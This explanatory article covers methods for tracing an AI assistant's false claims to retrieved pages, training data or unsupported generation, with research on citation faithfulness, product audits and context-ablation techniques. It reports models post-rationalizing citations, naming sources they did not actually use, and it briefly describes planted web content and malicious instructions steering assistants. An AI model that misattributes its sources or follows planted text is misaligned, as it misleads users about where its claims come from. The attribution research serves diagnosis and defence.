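# Tracing an AI assistant's false claim to retrieval, pretraining or generation

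## How an assistant produces a false claim, and three places it can come from

An AI assistant is a language model that a company offers to users, together with its search tools, instructions and the software that serves it. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and the AI answers in Google Search. Assistants sometimes make false claims, and a false claim looks the same on the screen wherever it came from. The assistant may have copied it from a web page it had just looked up, or learned it from the text its developer trained it on. The model may also have put together plausible words to make a claim that no text contained. Tracing a false claim means finding out which of these happened. The repair depends on the origin, because a bad web page can be corrected or ranked lower, but an invented claim has no source to correct.

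### From question to answer

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant when the footbridge in the town of Wexmoor opened. Builders started work in 1931, and the bridge opened in 1934. The assistant replies that it opened in 1931.

The model either starts by requesting a search or answers directly, without retrieving any documents. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for search in Claude, lists recent events, current prices and details about particular organizations as topics to search for, and established facts and science fundamentals as topics to answer directly.

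If a search does run, the assistant usually rewrites the user's question before sending it to the search engine. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns the question into one or more targeted queries, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. A question about the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then "CHS-114 conference 2025". The queries can also include facts that ChatGPT has saved about the user. Google describes a similar step, which it calls "query fan-out". A question about a lawn full of weeds sets off several searches at once, such as one for herbicides and another for removing weeds without chemicals. Errors can start at this step, because a query for "Wexmoor footbridge construction" brings back different pages from a query for the bridge's opening.

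The search engine then ranks the pages it finds. Google's AI answers use the same core ranking systems as its ordinary search results. Text from the top pages goes into the context, which is everything the model receives as input for one answer: instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Engineers use the term retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for this whole process of looking things up after the user asks a question.

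Not everything the search finds reaches the model. OpenAI lets developers set how much search text the model receives, and in newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude writes code that filters the results before they enter the context. A page can therefore appear in a list of search results even though the model received none of its text.

With the context in place, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

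P(answer | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × P(t₃ | context, t₁, t₂) × …

After the words "The footbridge opened in", the model might give 1934 a probability of 0.70 and 1931 a probability of 0.25, with the rest spread over other years. (These numbers are also invented, and they treat a year as one token.) The serving software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At a "temperature" setting of zero, it always takes the most likely token. At ordinary settings, one user in four would read 1931. Every later token depends on that year, so the next sentence may well describe the celebrations of 1931.

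### What training leaves in the model

The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on judgments of its answers. This later training affects its tone, how it uses search, and how readily it follows a document it is given.

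After pretraining, a model can state many facts without looking them up. Researchers call this parametric memory because the facts are stored in the model's parameters, or weights. Given "The capital of Hungary is", a model will probably continue with "Budapest". Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured this recall in 31 models on six kinds of fact, such as capitals, book authors and company founders. Recall improved steadily with model size. In the Pythia family, it rose from 13% correct at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. Parametric memory goes out of date. A model whose training text ends in 2025 learned that Argentina are the men's football world champions, which stopped being true when Spain won the 2026 final.

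### The three origins as counterfactuals

A text can contain a claim without having caused the assistant to make it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which agree with the output, from contributive sources, which helped to produce it. A page that corroborates an answer would corroborate the same answer from any other model. Whether a source contributed depends on what would have happened without it. For a training document, this means comparing the model as trained with the same model trained without that document.

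A document contributed to an answer if a model trained without it would give an answer with a different meaning, not just different wording. In Worledge and colleagues' example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without a document answered "3,475,000 meters", that document made no difference. If it answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed.

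The same reasoning gives a definition for each origin:

- A claim comes from **retrieval** if it would vanish when someone removed or changed the retrieved document.
- A claim comes from **pretraining** if it would vanish had the training passages that state it been absent.
- A claim is **unsupported generation** if neither the context nor the training text stated it.

Because the software samples its answers, one changed answer proves little, so "vanish" has to mean that the claim becomes rare or absent over many runs.

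*HalluLens*, a benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), has good examples of the last two sources, pretraining and generation. A model whose knowledge ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. That answer was wrong by late 2024, but it agrees with the training text, so Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination. In the other example, a model praises the unique collections of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Training still contributed to this claim, since a model that had never read about bookstores could not describe one, but no particular training passage states it.

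The retrieval definition is incomplete because a document can change an answer without containing it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which models gave correct answers from memory but failed to give them in over 60% of cases when an unrelated passage came before the question. Suppose a page about medieval poetry stops the model from recalling the right date for the footbridge, and the model makes one up. Removing the page would remove the false date, even though the page did not supply it. A removal test therefore needs a second check, that the document contains the claim or something a reader could mistake for it.

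The pretraining definition is harder to apply because it requires a model that researchers have rarely trained. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers deleted every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions, about 30% of a large web collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection. Both models did poorly on questions with few relevant documents, so deletion made little difference there.

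In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its training text and intermediate versions. They picked facts that the model first got right at the end of a short stretch of pretraining, went back to the start of that stretch, replaced some of the documents and trained again. Replacing every document that mentioned both halves of a fact (such as "Paris" and "France") lowered accuracy, but left it 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, or 17.3% to 43.7% of the text. Earlier training may explain part of the remaining accuracy, and so may chains of documents that link the two names indirectly. The experiments used mostly true facts and small models early in training. Still, the result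 suggests that a false claim may be hard to trace to a single passage, because removing the obvious passages may not stop a model from learning it.

### Mixed cases

The Wexmoor answer, 1931 instead of 1934, could have come about in several ways that fit no single heading neatly.

Suppose first that the assistant retrieved a correct page: "Work began in 1931, and the bridge opened in 1934." The model took the wrong year from this sentence. Without the page it would have said something else, so by the counterfactual test the claim comes from retrieval, even though the page contains no error. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) gives an idea of how common such misuse is. GPT-5-mini answered 1,540 questions about long conversations, using passages retrieved from them in nine different ways. On 11% to 46% of the questions, the search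 did not return enough information. On 4% to 8%, the model had at least one relevant passage and still answered wrongly, and on 0.4% to 1.4% it contradicted its own passages. This is one model on one benchmark, graded by another model, but it suggests checking what the search returned before checking how the model used it.

Now suppose the page gives only the correct year, 1934, while old guidebooks in the training text give 1931, and the model answers 1931 anyway. Parametric memory has overridden a correct document, so the error would remain even if the page were removed.

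How often this happens depends a lot on the set-up. Jeripity Venkata showed models a single false sentence that contradicted what they might have learned, then asked the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and all five models tested were less likely to follow the sentence on well-known subjects. When told to use their own knowledge, the five followed it between 6% and 71% of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the wording of the question alone could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points, and that later training increased this reliance in some model families and reduced it in others. Knowing that a model tends to follow documents therefore can't settle a particular case, because the original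 wording and the earlier conversation also matter.

In a third version, the retrieved page and the guidebooks both give 1931, so the claim is overdetermined, meaning either source alone would have produced it. Without the page, the model would still answer 1931 from memory, and without the guidebooks, it would still copy 1931 from the page. Running the two counterfactual tests separately would therefore wrongly suggest that neither source caused the claim, and only removing both together shows the dependence.

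Overdetermination must be very common for true claims, since an assistant often looks up what the model could have stated anyway. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Context or Knowledge*. A model answers "Paris" to a question about France's capital whether the document in front of it is about France or Canada. When asked afterwards for its source, it names the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. The researchers do not establish that such reports are accurate in general, but there may still be a fact about which source the model used. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, intervened on the internal computations of an older retrieval model, Atlas, and found that it relied more on the document when both sources were available. A removal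 test cannot detect this reliance, because the answer stays the same without the document.

### Cause and fault

Finding the origin of a claim does not settle who is to blame for it. Suppose a hobbyist's blog gives the wrong opening date, 1931, the town council's page gives 1934, and the assistant repeats the blog's date because the search engine ranked the blog first. The blog is a cause in the sense above, because the error would not have occurred without it. But the error also would not have occurred if the search engine had ranked the council's page first, or if the model had compared the two pages. One mistake can have several necessary conditions. Nadkarni and colleagues note that, for training data, showing that something is a cause does not show that it is the only one.

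Blaming one part of the system for a false claim requires a standard for what that part should have done, and the standard depends on the task. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that a model should usually let a document update its old knowledge, but should also resist false text planted in its input. Following the blog is therefore correct under the first rule but not the second. Ranking systems have a separate standard. OpenAI says its ranking is meant to help users find relevant and reliable information, and warns on the same help page that results can be wrong. For the outdated Olympics answer, one could fairly blame the missing search rather than the training text.

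*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the term "grounding violation" for an answer that has no support in the system's own document collection, whether or not it is true. A company that promises answers from its manuals therefore has a problem if the model answers from memory, even when the answer is correct. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answering from the wrong source raised error rates, but that using the right source did not guarantee a correct answer. Hidden instructions and faults in the serving software can also cause false claims.

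### Who can run which test

Most people who come across a false claim can run only the weakest tests. Someone who uses a model through a programming interface (API) can see more than an ordinary user, but not everything. OpenAI's API can list every URL the model consulted, often more than it cites, and usually the search queries too. Anthropic's returns queries, URLs and up to 150 characters of each cited passage, but encrypts the page content. Both let the API user restrict the search to chosen websites or turn it off. A few models, such as OLMo 2, have published weights and training text, so anyone with enough computing power can do much of what the model's developer can.

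| Who | What they have | Tests they can run | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with the answer and its links | The answer, and the cited pages as they stand now | Compare the claim with the cited pages | Passages the model received but did not cite; whether it relied on a cited page |
| An outsider who can repeat the question | Fresh answers; through an API, also URLs and control over search | Closed-book run (same question, retrieval off); context ablation (altering parts of the input) with documents of their own; prompts that test whether the model can reproduce a known passage | The original context, hidden instructions, and the search results of that day |
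| A deployer with logs | The original conversation, instructions and search records; full passages if it runs its own search | Compare the claim with the logged text; replay the original context with one document removed | Weights and training text, if it rents the model; page text that the provider encrypts |
| A developer with weights and training text | The model's internals and the documents that shaped it | Measurements inside the model; searches of the training text; influence functions (estimates, without retraining, of one training example's effect) | In practice, retraining a large model without the suspect passages; the original context, unless it also holds the logs |

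## Comparing the claim with the retrieved text and the citations

The simplest way to trace a false claim is to check whether it appears in the text the assistant retrieved. This requires a good record of what the model received, but not access to the model's weights.

### Recovering the record and splitting the answer

For the Wexmoor footbridge, a complete record would contain the user's question, the assistant's search query, the passages that reached the model, the hidden instructions, the model version and the answer. The query might show that the assistant searched for the bridge's construction instead of its opening. The instructions might tell the model to prefer its own knowledge. Outsiders should save the answer straight away, because Google can give different AI answers to the same search seconds apart, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article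 reprinted by the Miami Herald in 2026.

The next step is to split the answer into single claims, because claims in the same sentence can have different origins. Suppose the assistant wrote, "The footbridge opened in 1931, was the work of a local engineer and is the oldest in the county." The date might come from a web page and the engineer from the training text, while the model might have made up the part about the county.

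Splitting the answer into claims also shows which of them have citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model was asked how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answered that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. It attached five citations to the word "novel" and the title, but none to the answer, "three months".

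Each claim then gets one of three verdicts: stated, contradicted or absent. A page that reads "The bridge opened in 1931" states the false claim. A page that reads "Work began in 1931, and the bridge opened in 1934" contradicts it, although a text search for "1931" would find a match. If the only page is about Wexmoor's market, the claim is absent.

### Automatic checks and their errors

A person can check one answer by hand, but auditing thousands requires software. The traditional tool is an entailment model, a fairly small model that judges whether a claim must be true if a given passage is true. Newer options include fact-checking models such as AlignScore and MiniCheck, and LLM judges, which are general language models asked whether the passage supports the claim.

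*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compares all of these checks on the same sentences and source texts. Each score below is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen unsupported sentence a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1.

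| Check | RAGTruth (summaries, text from data, question answering) | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge did best throughout, but on RAGBench it still ranked more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. It had only 14 billion parameters, so a larger model would probably do better. It also used about 28 times as much computation per sentence as MiniCheck. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck scored higher when given the full context (0.831) than when given one chunk at a time (0.792), perhaps because some sentences draw on more than one chunk.

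An auditor can't work out from an AUC alone how many mistakes to expect at a chosen cutoff. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports error rates for an entailment model called TRUE-NLI. People labeled 115 question-context pairs by whether the context was enough to answer the question. TRUE-NLI was also given the correct answer and judged whether the context entailed it. Of the contexts it accepted, people had labeled 94% as enough. But it missed 27% of the contexts that people had labeled as enough, slightly more than the 24% missed by a plain text search for the correct answer. Some of these misses occur because a context can be enough to answer a question without entailing the benchmark's preferred answer.

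Misses are the more damaging error for tracing. If the software overlooks the sentence on the hobbyist's blog that gives 1931, the investigator will search the training text for an error that came from the blog. Reading the passages by hand is worthwhile when there is only one claim to check.

### Whether the passages could answer the question

If the retrieved passages don't contain the false claim, it helps to know whether they offered any answer. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient when it has all the information needed for a definite answer. Formally, a context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C.

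You can apply this definition without knowing the true answer, and A′ may be false, so the blog that says 1931 is sufficient context for the Wexmoor question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 pairs. Joren and colleagues then used the model to sort the questions in three benchmarks. In one, Musique, whose questions require several facts, 55.4% came with insufficient context.

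The models in this experiment date from 2024. With sufficient context, they usually gave more wrong answers than refusals. Both refusals and wrong answers were more common when the context was insufficient. The models also refused less often with retrieval than without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34% to 31%. A search that returns nothing useful may therefore still lead to a false claim, because the model might have declined to answer without it.

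When a model answers wrongly despite sufficient context, it may have failed to combine facts in the passages, or the passages may have given a different answer from the benchmark's. In many cases, Joren and colleagues found it hard to tell what had gone wrong.

Even when the retrieved documents don't contain enough information to answer a question, they may have contributed to a false answer. Models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They had learned some of the answers in pretraining and could guess others, such as yes-or-no questions, but sometimes the documents supplied part of the answer. One question asked about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* and her role in the series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model had to take the name from the context and the role from pretraining. A false answer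 could also combine material from both sources.

### Search failures and reading failures

The agent-memory experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows how much the mix of errors depends on the search method. They stored long conversations as raw chunks of three turns, as a list of facts extracted by a model, or as one summary per session. They searched each store by similarity of meaning, by keywords, or by both, with a second model reranking the combined results. GPT-5-mini received the top five entries.

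Yuan and colleagues count an error as a retrieval failure when the search returned too little information, even if the store lacked the detail. If the search returned a relevant entry and the answer was still wrong, they call it a utilization failure. They use "hallucination" only for answers that contradict the retrieved entries, which is much narrower than the usual meaning.

The reported percentages imply that retrieval failures made up 91% of all errors in the worst set-up, keyword search over extracted facts, and 61% in the best, combined search over raw chunks. For raw chunks, switching from keyword to combined search cut retrieval failures from 35% of questions to 11%, while utilization failures rose slightly, from 5% to 6%. Better search therefore leaves fewer errors in total, but a larger share of them come from how the model uses the text it receives.

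Some cases fit more than one class. For example, if a question needs two facts and the search finds only one, the model has a relevant entry but not sufficient context. LLM judges made the classifications, so the figures also include the judges' mistakes.

In *MEMGUARD*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same conversations but traced errors one step further back, to when the system wrote its memories. They distinguished factuality errors, where the conversation contained the right answer but the model gave a wrong one, from unverifiability errors, where the conversation did not contain enough evidence for any answer but the model answered anyway. They then used a set of rules to compare the conversation, the stored memories, the retrieved entries and the answer, and to assign each error to the earliest stage that had failed: writing, retrieval or composition (putting the evidence together).

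This procedure assigned 97.7% of unverifiability errors to writing and 63.8% of factuality errors to retrieval. GPT-5.2 then gave each error a finer label within its stage, and human reviewers agreed with 93% of those labels. Picking the earliest failed stage is a convention, because a model that receives a bad memory might still have detected the problem.

In one of their examples, a user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system stores this as "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches" and drops a warning about asthma. When the assistant later repeats the stored sentence to the user, its claim matches the retrieved text exactly, even though the system introduced the error when it wrote the entry. For an assistant with a memory feature, the investigator therefore has to check the stored entries against the original conversations.

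### Correct and faithful citations

Most users never see the retrieved passages, so they can check only the citations. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful if the document also was in the retrieved context and had a causal effect on the statement.

Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It may generate the answer from what it learned and then look for a document to cite, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. If it cites a page that contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites a page about Berlin's nightlife, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful. Some systems write the whole answer first and find sources in a separate step, which makes their citations unfaithful by design.

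Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone gives no reason to cite that passage, so a model that cites the source it actually used should keep its original citation.

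When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it was a random passage, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They added a control that the original lacked by measuring how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words. Subtracting this rate leaves the effect of the planted words.

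In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary. Citations moved this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two question sets based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control rate was zero because the researchers had picked passages that the model had not cited for that claim.

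The control made a large difference for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its answer. Without planting, it cited all of them, because the researchers had chosen them on that basis. Counting only citations for the planted claim gave 11% to 20%. Khan and Bhuyan's rates are far lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the two experiments used different models and different planted phrases, and Khan and Bhuyan also counted cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the answer. It is hard to say which difference matters most.

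A moved citation shows that the model selects citations partly by matching words. It does not show that the answer came from memory, since the model could have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then cited the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan add that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to use the passages. On any of these readings, the citation is weak evidence of which document produced the answer.

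Training a model to search better does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages, at 5.9% against 2.9%. The experiment could have missed improvements smaller than about seven percentage points, and the agents were given fixed passages instead of searching for their own.

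### Audits of cited answers

Audits of public products mostly measure whether citations are correct, because outsiders can rarely alter the pages a model receives. The New York Times asked the start-up Oumi to audit Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers that appear above ordinary search results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to the Miami Herald reprint. The share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

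Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, reported in its own account that with Gemini 3, 39% of the answers were both correct and fully supported, and the links supported 67% of individual claims. An answer counted as correct if it got the requested fact right, but as fully supported only if the links supported every claim in it. An answer with the right date and a link that confirmed it could therefore fail because of an unsupported extra detail. Oumi compared each claim with the fragments of text that the links pointed to, not with the whole page.

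Software judged both accuracy and support. Oumi checked a small sample by hand and found that the support judge made few errors, but one of its checks covered only 25 answers. Google objected that the questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark that contains some wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for.

A newer audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), answers part of that objection. The researchers ran 55,393 searches trending on Google in March and April 2026, and 13.7% of them produced an AI Overview. They split these answers into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with its cited pages. They found no support for 11.0% of the claims. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of all claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not mention the other 7.0%.

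Oumi's figure for unsupported claims, 33%, is three times as high. The lower figure doesn't show that Google improved between February and March, because the audits used different questions and software to judge support, and Oumi looked only at fragments. Neither figure is an error rate, since unsupported claims can be true and sources can be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that claim support was largely independent of the credibility of the cited sites, so choosing better sources would not by itself make the summaries match them.

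They also found that 29.8% of the cited sites were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Repeating the search and reading the top results to reconstruct the model's input would therefore miss many of its sources.

More thorough audits exist for "deep research" agents, which search many pages and write long reports. The benchmark ReportBench, for example, checks cited statements against their sources and uncited ones by searching the web. But according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, no benchmark yet traces a claim all the way through its citation and the passage to the reliability of the source.

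### From a match to a cause

The New York Times article includes a case much like the Wexmoor bridge. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview answered 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986. The answer linked to a Facebook page that did not give the date, a travel blog that was inexact and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The Wikipedia page is an obvious possible source of the error. But Gemini may instead have learned 1987 in pretraining, perhaps from an older copy of the same page, and attached the link afterward.

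The same article describes an experiment by the journalist Thomas Germain. He published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, with himself in first place. A day later, Google ranked him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited his win. In this case, the match between the claim and the post is close to proof that the claim came from retrieval, because the championship existed only in his post, so no model could have learned about it months earlier.

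The difference comes down to how likely the match would have been anyway. Let q be the probability that the retrieved passages would contain the false claim even if the model had taken it from somewhere else. If the model did copy the claim from the passages, a match is certain, so by Bayes' rule:

odds of copying after a match = odds of copying before × 1/q

As an invented example, suppose the odds start at one to one. If half of all pages on the subject repeat a common mistake, q is about 0.5, and a match raises the odds only to two to one. For an error on a single obscure blog, q might be 0.01, and a match raises the odds to a hundred to one. Common misconceptions are hard to trace this way because the pages a search finds today resemble the pages the model learned from. The formula also treats the origins as mutually exclusive. If the model would have answered 1931 with or without the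 page, the claim is overdetermined. To find that out, the investigator has to remove the page and ask again.

If the claim is absent from the retrieved passages, the model can't have copied it from them, but this reasoning works only if the record of what the model received is complete. Oumi assumed that Gemini received the linked fragments along with each page's title and address, but acknowledged that Google might also have given it other parts of those pages, or sources that the answer did not list. Cited pages can also change after the answer appears. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites research in which generative search engines answered from the model's internal knowledge without searching the live web. A user who sees no links can't tell whether the assistant searched without showing its sources or never searched.

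Even when the record of retrieved text is complete, a claim's absence from it rules out only direct copying. When someone asked Google in which year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the AI Overview answered that there was no record of his induction, although it linked to the organization's website, which lists him among its 165 inductees. The model may have overlooked his name in the list, or it may have received only a part of the page that did not include him. A log of the retrieved text would distinguish these explanations.

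A log would not be enough to trace the false claim if the model had misread the correct page about the Wexmoor bridge. That page contradicts the claim, so comparing the two would seem to rule out the page as the source.

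## Removing documents and asking again

Removing the page and asking again would expose the misreading. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also points out that when a model misreads a fact, a check for supporting text may find nothing, while a removal test leads to the sentence the model misread.

### One document at a time

This kind of test, context ablation, works best on the original context from a log. It goes like this:

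1. Divide the context into parts, which can be documents, paragraphs or sentences.
2. Choose one claim from the answer, such as "1931", and keep the words before it fixed.
3. Measure how likely the model is to make the claim with every part in place.
4. Take out one part, leave everything else alone and measure again.
5. Put the part back and repeat with the next one.

An investigator who sees only the model's text has to ask the question many times and count how often 1931 appears. This often means skipping step 2, because the model writes each answer afresh. If the investigator can see the model's probabilities, one calculation per version of the context is enough. The model receives the context, the question and the words "The footbridge opened in", and the investigator reads off the probability of "1931".

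The leave-one-out score compares the two measurements:

score = log p(claim | question, all documents) − log p(claim | question, all documents but one)

Suppose the probability of "1931" is 0.80 with the hobbyist's blog in the context and 0.10 without it. The score is log(0.80/0.10), or about 2.08 in natural logarithms, so the blog made the claim eight times as likely. A score of zero means removing the document did not change the claim's probability. A negative score means the document made the claim less likely, as the town council's page with the correct date might.

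Keeping the earlier words fixed can hide a document's influence on later claims. If the answer reads "The bridge opened in 1931. It is 95 years old," the model can work out the age from its own first sentence, so removing the blog barely affects the second. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this problem using a person's birth year and age. The investigator should therefore test the earliest claim from which the others follow.

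### Cheaper ways to search a long context

A leave-one-out test of 100 sentences takes 101 passes through the model, one for the full context and one for each removal. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, found three ways to cut the cost, which they tested mainly on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters:

- Removing a sentence does not affect the model's calculations for the text before it, so software can store and reuse them. In theory this halves the work. In practice it made the test about 1.6 times as fast.
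- The investigator can remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. The score for a whole paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- A smaller model from the same family can do the scoring. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the large one, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model 0.88.

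Some combinations of these shortcuts ran 300 or more times faster and still matched the large model's scores better than other methods that take little compute, such as attention weights. However, the shortcuts can miss sentences. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-ranked sentences left out 15% of those that stood out for the large model. For a single disputed claim, it makes sense to search with the small model and then confirm the result with the model that gave the answer.

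ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sentences at once. For each trial, it keeps or drops every sentence with equal probability and records the probability p of the original claim. It then fits a linear model to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the method fits the weights with LASSO, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. A small number of trials can therefore be enough. In one example, 32 trials gave a good fit for a context of 98 sentences about Antarctica.

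With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and two other methods at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the answer's probability. It also ranked malicious instructions planted in a document as the most influential text more than 95% of the time, so it could help when someone has tampered with a page. Liu and colleagues report that their shortcuts are as accurate as ContextCite with far less computation. However, they measured accuracy as agreement with leave-one-out scores, which favors their approach.

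Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, a paper published at the ICLR 2026 conference, remove one sentence at a time but compare more than the probability of the claim. At each token of the answer, they compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, with and without the sentence. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

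P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/M) weighted by P. The result is zero when P and Q are the same and at most one bit, when they don't overlap at all. Adding up the results for every word in the answer gives the removed sentence's score. When a model answered "A mosquito has two wings," removing the sentence about wings changed the probabilities most at the word "two".

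On average, this method was about 10.7% more accurate than earlier ones at picking the sentence that human annotators had marked as evidence, and it ran up to three times as fast. It needs one pass per sentence, so ContextCite with 32 trials takes less compute when the context has more than 32 sentences. The accuracy figure measures agreement with annotators about which sentence supports the answer, and that sentence may not be the one that caused it. The divergence also has no sign, so it cannot show whether a page made the claim more or less likely.

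If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues suggest labeling the answer "low-evidence", because it came from memory or the passages were irrelevant. But every sentence can also score low because two passages state the same thing.

### When two documents repeat the error

Suppose the assistant retrieved both the hobbyist's blog and a travel site, and each gives 1931. The numbers in this table are invented.

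| Documents left in the context | Probability of "1931" | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Blog and travel site | 0.90 | – |
| Travel site only | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Blog only | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 2.89 |

Each document scores almost zero when removed alone, because the other still supplies the date. When both are removed, the claim drops from 90% to 5%. An investigator who only removed documents one at a time would look for the error in the training text instead.

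The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles this better. It averages what a document adds over every order in which the documents could enter the context. The blog adds 2.88 if it enters first and 0.02 if it enters second, so its share is 1.45. The travel site gets 1.44. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares the two rules and finds that leave-one-out greatly underrates duplicated supporting sentences. The drawback is the amount of computation, since ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls the full calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents, and notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

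Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect of such copies in long documents with charts and tables. They gave four models six pages each, with the needed fact in at least two places, and kept the 25 to 32 questions that each model answered correctly. When they covered the copy that the benchmark listed as the evidence, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every known copy. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct in the first test but not in the second, so removing a single passage would have hidden their dependence on the document. These answers were correct, but a model should be able to copy a repeated mistake in the same way.

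ContextCite didn't solve the problem. When the pages contained another copy, the listed passage got only about a third of the score it would get as the only source.

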